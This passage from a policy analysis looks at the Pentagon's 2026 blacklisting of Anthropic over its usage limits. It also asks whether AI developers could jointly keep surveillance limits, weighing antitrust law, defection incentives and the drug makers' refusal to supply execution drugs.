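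Neither case can make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's limits. Lin, who ruled for the company on nearly everything, called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". If Anthropic won every remaining appeal, it could compete for military work again and sell to contractors who do that work, but the Pentagon could still choose a supplier that doesn't impose those limits.

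### How a designation reaches an integrator's customers

The government took four measures against Anthropic, and they affected different customers.

| Measure | Who had to stop using Claude | Result in court | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Every federal agency | Lin found unlawful retaliation | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| Hegseth's announcement | Any military contractor, even in civilian work | Lin ruled it unlawful; the government conceded it had no statutory basis | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
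| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers to national security systems | Lin set it aside | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| Section 4713 designation | The Pentagon, and contractors in their Pentagon work | The D.C. Circuit upheld it | National Law Review |

The last measure works through contracts. A standard federal clause bars contractors from providing or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The Pentagon can add the clause to a contract, or modify the contract to name Anthropic. The National Law Review reports that contractors have also received requests, in varying forms, to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products.

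Anthropic had used Palantir's contracts to pass its limits on to the military. The Pentagon has reversed this flow-down and now uses its own contracts to make integrators and other suppliers remove Claude.

Suppose a company sells maintenance software to the Navy and to airlines, and its programmers use Claude for both. To sign the certificate, the company must keep Claude out of the Navy work. But the same programmers may do both jobs, and the company's accounting software may have Claude built in. The National Law Review says it is unclear whether the ban covers such office systems, so some contractors may remove Anthropic's products altogether.

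Anthropic can then lose much more revenue than the ban requires. Suppose the company spends $5 million a year on Claude, and only $500,000 of that supports Navy work. If it switches only the Navy work to GPT, Anthropic loses $500,000. But if separating the two teams costs the company more than switching both to GPT, Anthropic loses the whole $5 million. A model-agnostic platform makes this more likely because it lowers the cost of switching both teams.

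Something similar happened before Lin suspended the measures in March. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no part in the military dispute, from Claude to a rival model. More than a hundred business customers also contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts about the government's actions. Trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said some members would have to rebuild what they sold to the government.

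Lin's March order relieved some of this pressure but did not stop the Section 4713 ban, which the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend on 8 April. MeriTalk reported that the judges compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interference in how the military obtained AI during a war.

### What refusal cost Anthropic

The contract was small beside the other losses Anthropic expected. Its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The company told Lin that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most the agreement could pay in an average year.

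Those estimates are Anthropic's own and assume the courts let every measure stand. Lin called them unrebutted, meaning the government offered no evidence against them. In March the company had given the D.C. Circuit a much wider range, saying cancellations could be worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. By October Anthropic was saying the blacklisting had already cost it billions in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The loss to date is probably smaller than the forecast, because the broadest measures applied for only about a month.

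Anthropic also gained from the dispute, most visibly when the boycott of ChatGPT helped take Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. The effect on revenue is unclear, because free downloads earn nothing unless users subscribe. Still, the surge showed that a public refusal can attract customers, at least for a company that already sells to consumers.

The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, about 0.02% of that. A valuation reflects expected earnings, not money the company can spend, but investors evidently did not think the Pentagon had ruined Anthropic.

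The government also pointed Lin to news reports from April and June about Anthropic's growing revenue. She gave them little weight because her order was already protecting the company. She was right that the growth doesn't show how the full ban would have affected Anthropic, but it does show that the company could withstand the narrower ban, which remained in force throughout.

Anthropic also had a model that the government wanted. In April it announced Mythos, which finds software vulnerabilities, and news reports that month said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. Evidently, a developer with an unusually good model can keep dealing with a government that has blacklisted it. But Anthropic was offering Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, where its two limits hardly matter, so this cooperation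 does not show that the government had accepted those limits.

Anthropic therefore survived its refusal, but it could no longer prevent the two uses it had refused to support, because the Pentagon could turn to other companies' models. The public evidence doesn't show that the Pentagon has carried out either use.

### Could a smaller developer do the same?

A smaller developer would probably have much more trouble surviving a designation. Suppose a firm has annual revenue of $60 million, with $20 million from the Pentagon, $25 million from defence contractors and $15 million from everyone else. Refusing a contract term might cost it the Pentagon's $20 million. A designation could cost it the contractors' $25 million as well, leaving a quarter of its revenue. If the firm spends $50 million a year and has $30 million in the bank, it would run out of money in about ten months.

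The courts might not act in time. Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a temporary order in California within 17 days, but the final ruling there took more than five months. The Section 4713 designation was still in force more than eight months after Hegseth signed it, when the government opposed a rehearing. Anthropic had to pay lawyers for two cases at once. A small firm with a good case might still have to accept the Pentagon's terms before any court ruled.

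It would also be slower to rebuild its military business. Anthropic's clearance to support top-secret work took 18 months of vetting. A firm that lost such a clearance might have to repeat the vetting before it could compete.

The threat alone may be enough to make a small firm give up a limit. Seventeen former national-security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, made a similar argument to the D.C. Circuit in October, writing that no company could keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Officials have used the power against one AI developer over its usage limits, so it is too early to say that any safeguard they dislike would lead to a designation. But a firm with ten months of money could not risk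 a designation to keep its limit.

Refusing quietly might not help either. The government told Lin that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without commenting publicly, and the D.C. Circuit also treated the refusal itself as the reason for the ban. Lin, however, thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, which suggests that a quiet refusal would have been safer.

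Declining work before the military depends on the model appears safer for a developer. Google left the drone-swarm contest, and the Pentagon still signed a classified agreement with it that spring. A small firm could likewise turn down a contract and lose only that contract. This would keep its model out of that use, but the Pentagon could give the work to another bidder.

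## Could developers keep a common standard?

When one developer turns down work, another bidder can take it. A common standard would prevent that only if every developer with a capable model refused the same use and kept refusing when the government offered the work to whichever company gave in first.

### Four possible forms

Developers could make the same promise separately. Altman described something similar on 27 February 2026, when he said OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines and that other companies "also independently agree with" them, according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The standard would hold only if every capable developer made the promise, since any that didn't could take the work. The public would notice if a company edited its usage policy, but not if it signed a secret contract with weaker terms. The developer of an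 open-weight model could promise too, but could not take the model back from a customer that ignored the limit.

Developers would go further if they signed a common written code and paid an outside auditor to check that their contracts contained the limit and that customers respected it. The auditor would need the integrator's usage records, so integrators would have to join, and the agency would have to grant the auditor access. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that in February OpenAI wanted the Pentagon to accept researchers with security clearances who could track how its technology was used. Auditors with that access might find a breach within months, but they would not see an open-weight model running on the agency's own computers.

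Developers could also put an identical clause in every sales contract and require cloud hosts and integrators to pass it on to the final user. All of those companies would have to agree. The integrator would probably notice a breach first, because it runs the platform, and would then have to report its own customer. An open-weight model's licence could contain the same clause, but Nvidia has reportedly promised the Pentagon not to use its licence that way.

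Congress could make the limit mandatory by statute, either by binding the agencies themselves or by requiring every supplier to write it into its government contracts. Inspectors general and congressional committees could look for breaches. Only a rule for agencies would cover open-weight models that agencies had already downloaded.

### One clause and four models

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google adopt this invented clause on mass domestic surveillance:

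> The customer will not use the model to build or search profiles of people in the United States from personal data bought or collected in bulk, unless a court has approved the search for each person. The integrator will include this clause in every contract that gives access to the model.

An integrator's platform offers Claude, GPT, Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron. An analyst has bought location records for two million phones and wants a list of everyone who attended at least two political rallies last month. Using Claude, GPT or Gemini for this would break the clause, which applies to all three. But Nvidia has not adopted the clause, so the analyst can use Nemotron without breaking any contract.

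The three developers could close this gap by making the integrator apply the rule to every model on its platform. Palantir's software could probably enforce much of it, since the platform's permissions already control which data each tool can reach. But Palantir would then be restricting how a major customer uses Nvidia's Nemotron, and it would have little reason to agree unless losing Claude, GPT and Gemini together would hurt it more than imposing the restriction. Even if Palantir agreed, the agency could run Nemotron outside Palantir's platform.

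Each developer's wording would have to match exactly. If Google's version allowed emergency searches for 72 hours without court approval and Anthropic's did not, officials would send those searches to Gemini.

An auditor could also miss a breach. Suppose the analyst splits the job into 2,000 small requests, such as matching one phone to one address, on a platform that handles 10 million requests a month. An auditor who reads 1,000 of that month's requests at random has about an 18% chance of seeing any of them. If the profiling and the audits both continued at the same monthly rate for a year, the chance would rise to about 91%, but the auditor would still have to recognise what a single harmless-looking request was for. Searching the records for unusual patterns would work better than reading a random sample.

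### What developers already coordinate

No public agreement among developers contains a clause like this. Their main standing body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, and they work on common tests for risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The forum does not set terms for government customers. xAI and Nvidia, which later accepted some of the Pentagon's broadest terms, were not members in 2024.

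On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a different kind of coordination in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes its three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators access to their systems much like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on common checks, so that a model with a certain dangerous ability would have to pass safety tests before anyone developed it further. Finally, non-democratic governments would join a system of inspections. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, expressed agreement the same day.

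These steps concern how companies build and release models. An evaluator inside Anthropic would not see what an analyst asked Claude on a classified network, because Anthropic could not see it. But if the job included reading contracts, the evaluator might see that a developer had quietly accepted looser terms.

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September covers companies' internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. None of its reported terms limits what the government may do with a model. Its membership is closer to what a common standard would need, since xAI and Nvidia signed along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the government that arranged the accord is also the customer that a limit on surveillance would restrict. Chen (2026) reports a further worry in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, that large developers can absorb the cost of safety rules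 more easily than small ones.

Other arrangements are harder to check. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and AI companies were working on safety measures they had not made public.

### When competitors refuse a government buyer

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without considering the competitors' reasons. A group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone, can fall under either approach. A company that decides on its own to refuse a customer does not violate Section 1, because it has made no agreement with a competitor.

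The U.S. Supreme Court considered a boycott of a government buyer in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). In 1983 about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., handled most of the criminal cases in which the city paid for the defence. Federal law capped their fees at $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. They agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more, and about 90% of them stopped. Within ten days, officials believed the courts were close to collapse. The city raised the rate to $35 an hour, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said would cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year.

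The court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that the increase gave poor defendants better lawyers. It still held the boycott illegal per se. The FTC did not have to prove that the lawyers had market power, and the good their boycott might do was no defence. The lawyers also relied on an earlier case, *Noerr*, which lets competitors campaign together for a law, even one that would harm their rivals. The court answered that the lawyers had gone beyond campaigning, because they had jointly refused to work in order to get the law they wanted.

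The lawyers' other argument relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Black residents of a Mississippi county boycotted white merchants from 1966 to demand racial equality, and the merchants sued over their losses. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott. In 1990 the Court said this precedent did not protect the lawyers, because the residents were customers who wanted equal rights and no special advantage, while the lawyers were competitors who wanted higher pay.

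AI developers that jointly refused to allow mass surveillance would resemble both groups. They would be defending rights rather than asking for money, as the residents were, but they would also be competitors withholding a service from a government that needed it, as the lawyers were. They would also gain commercially, because none of them could lose a contract to a rival with looser terms. In the lawyers' case, the appeals court found a restraint of trade in suppliers "collectively refusing to satisfy [the government's demand] except upon their own terms", in a passage the Supreme Court reproduced. Developers holding to a common standard would closely fit that description.

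A court could treat the two cases differently because the 1990 ruling relied heavily on the lawyers' aim of raising their own fees. No court has decided whether competitors may agree to limit how the government uses AI, so a developer's lawyers could not promise that such an agreement was legal. The Justice Department and the FTC would decide whether to bring a federal case, and both answer to the same president as the Pentagon. The government can also sue as a buyer for three times its losses.

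### What lawyers say about safety agreements

Recent legal analysis is mostly about agreements to slow AI development, but much of it also applies to limits on use. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares three designs for a pause. Developers that each decide independently to pause after a dangerous test result face little legal risk, because they have no agreement. A formal agreement to pause could be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test could still stop another company's work. Felstead points out that promises, notification, checking and penalties make an agreement more effective but also help prove that it exists.

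By the same reasoning, separate public commitments to refuse surveillance would be the safest option legally but the weakest in practice. A statute would largely remove the antitrust risk, since a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. A use limit reduces supply less than a pause does, because every model stays on the market. But it targets a particular customer, so it looks more like a boycott.

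Felstead doubts that a safety argument would persuade a court even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more hopeful. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he thinks the law protects agreements that prevent catastrophes as "ancillary restraints", which are limits that a legitimate joint project needs. But a bare agreement to refuse surveillance contracts has no obvious joint project behind it. Developers might do better to research together how to detect mass profiling, or to draft a model clause through a standards body and then decide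 separately whether to adopt it.

Developers would also need to draft the standard so that it sets a minimum and leaves each of them free to be stricter. European regulators fined carmakers about $1 billion after the companies worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

The experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The department and the FTC opened an inquiry in February into new guidance on cooperation between competitors, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to protect joint work on AI safety. *State Attorneys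 General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* reports that state enforcers opposed special exceptions for any industry.

The administration has been unreceptive. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also rejects an exemption and proposes another way to structure safety talks. A review letter for a refusal aimed at the Pentagon would be even harder to get, because the government would be approving limits on its own freedom.

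Even separate public statements may expose developers to antitrust claims. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies' executives made an illegal deal largely through Amodei's essay and the replies to it the same day, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

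In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). If the plaintiffs win, a chief executive who publicly endorsed a rival's surveillance limit would face a similar risk. Announcing the same limit without mentioning a rival would be safer.

### The first developer to give in

Suppose, using invented figures, that four developers equally share $400 million a year of ordinary government work, and all of them refuse surveillance work. The government then offers the whole $400 million to any developer that drops this limit, split equally if several do. Dropping it costs a developer $150 million in lost customers and staff.

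The first developer to drop the limit would have $250 million after the cost of doing so, instead of its original $100 million. The others would have nothing, so a second would also drop the limit, because half the work is worth $200 million. A third would get only $133 million, less than the cost of dropping the limit, so it would keep the limit. The surveillance could go ahead even though two developers still had the limit.

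After the second developer followed, the first would have only $50 million a year, half of what it had when everyone refused. If it expected a rival to follow quickly, it would do better to keep the limit. But if it expected a rival to give in anyway, it would prefer $50 million to nothing. So the result depends on what each developer believes the others will do, which is why the employees tried, in their letter, to tell the two companies where their staff stood.

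The customer can influence those beliefs. In February, Michael said that OpenAI and Google had agreed in principle to the Pentagon's terms, although neither had signed, according to Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic*. A developer that believed him had less reason to hold out. xAI had actually accepted the terms, so a standard that didn't include it would have left the Pentagon with a capable supplier.

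A joint refusal would protect developers from some kinds of retaliation. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because other companies were willing to replace it, but excluding every leading developer would leave the Pentagon without their models. It could still offer one developer better terms, try to compel supply, or pay a newer company to adapt an open-weight model.

Public commitments make giving in more damaging to a company's reputation. Just Security argued that if companies abandon their red lines for a powerful customer, the public will see their safety commitments as "marketing slogans" and doubt their later promises too. This risk matters more to a company that sells to consumers, and it did not stop Google from dropping its weapons pledge in 2025. The damage also depends on how popular the limit is. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government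 overreach* (2026) claims that both of Anthropic's limits have bipartisan support, though the group was campaigning for them.

If staff resign, the revenue from a government contract may not make up for the loss, because a company may struggle to replace its best researchers. Staff can also organise across companies with less legal risk than their chief executives, as long as they urge their own employers to act and do not agree on terms of sale. But only one prominent resignation followed OpenAI's deal, and a few departures would not outweigh a large contract.

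### Drug makers and executions

Drug companies have already tried to stop governments from executing people with drugs the companies sold through distributors. Until about 2010, most American states began lethal injections with the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. Hospira, the only American supplier, stopped making it in January 2011 after Italy objected to the drug being made there for executions. States switched to pentobarbital, which the Danish company Lundbeck sold for epilepsy and other conditions.

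In July 2011 Lundbeck stopped supplying the drug through ordinary wholesalers. It began reviewing every order, refused orders from prisons in states that carried out executions, and made buyers promise in writing not to resell the drug without permission. Hospitals could still get it. Lundbeck sold the product to Akorn later that year, and Akorn agreed to keep the restrictions.

Other manufacturers followed one at a time, under pressure from campaigners and investors. European rules also restricted exports of some of the drugs. In May 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, restricted seven drugs. It required distributors to agree not to resell them to prisons for executions, and government buyers to certify that they wanted them for patient care. By then more than 20 companies had similar limits, which amounted to something close to a common standard, though the companies had apparently not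 agreed on one. States had lost their last open-market source of approved execution drugs.

Some drugs still reached prisons. In 2012 a distributor mistakenly sent an anaesthetic to Missouri's prisons and pleaded for its return, but the state kept it until 2013. In April 2017 the distributor McKesson sued Arkansas, saying the state had bought a drug without revealing that it was for executions. A judge blocked the drug's use, but the state's supreme court lifted the order and Arkansas executed four men that month. The manufacturer Alvogen had more success in Nevada in 2018, when a judge stopped an execution hours before it was due.

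Texas and other states also bought execution drugs from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and had made no promise to the manufacturers. Many states passed laws to hide their suppliers' names. Alabama began using nitrogen gas to execute prisoners in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025.

The restrictions still caused long delays in some places. South Carolina, which had trouble finding drugs, carried out no executions between 2011 and 2024. Nationally, executions fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016, though court rulings and changing public opinion also contributed. The number was above 40 again in 2025.

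An AI integrator is in much the same position as a drug distributor, and one careless or unwilling integrator could let a forbidden use through. Small companies that adapt open-weight models could do what compounding pharmacies did. Secret contracts would help a government hide who supplied it, as the states' secrecy laws did. A common limit would therefore probably delay a determined customer, perhaps for years, but not stop it permanently.

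But the drug makers had several advantages that AI developers lack. Executions were a tiny market, so refusing to supply them cost almost nothing, whereas a developer that refused a government use could lose its other government work. Distributors depended on drug makers for their main business with hospitals, so they had good reason to obey. Palantir, by contrast, depends heavily on the government and can replace one developer's model with another's. A manufacturer can also exclude prisons because they are separate buyers, but the same analyst might use a model for translation in the morning and surveillance in the afternoon.

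A vial of an execution drug can be used only once, while a model that an agency already has can process millions of requests until someone removes it. Executions are also public, and lawyers for condemned prisoners have a strong reason to find out where the drugs came from, whereas people under secret surveillance would not know there was anything to investigate.

### What would show that a standard can hold

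Contracts could provide the first evidence that developers can keep a common standard. If OpenAI, Google and xAI each published the same contractual ban on profiling Americans from purchased data, without exceptions that the Pentagon alone interprets, officials could no longer avoid the ban by switching between their models. The ban would also have to survive a contract renewal or a change of leadership to show that the standard can last.

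A refusal that cost the second developer money would be stronger evidence. If the Pentagon took work away from one company over the ban and offered it to a rival without the ban, and the rival turned it down, each developer would have better reason to trust the others. Nothing like this happened in 2026.

An integrator would also have to enforce the ban on models whose developers had never asked for it. If Palantir refused to let Nemotron do the profiling and kept its customer, the standard would have held against the easiest workaround on a platform, which is switching models. Auditors with security clearances could then check whether the work had moved elsewhere by comparing the agency's data purchases with its records of model use. If the agency bought large amounts of location data but had no matching work on the platform, the auditors would have a reason to look for another model.
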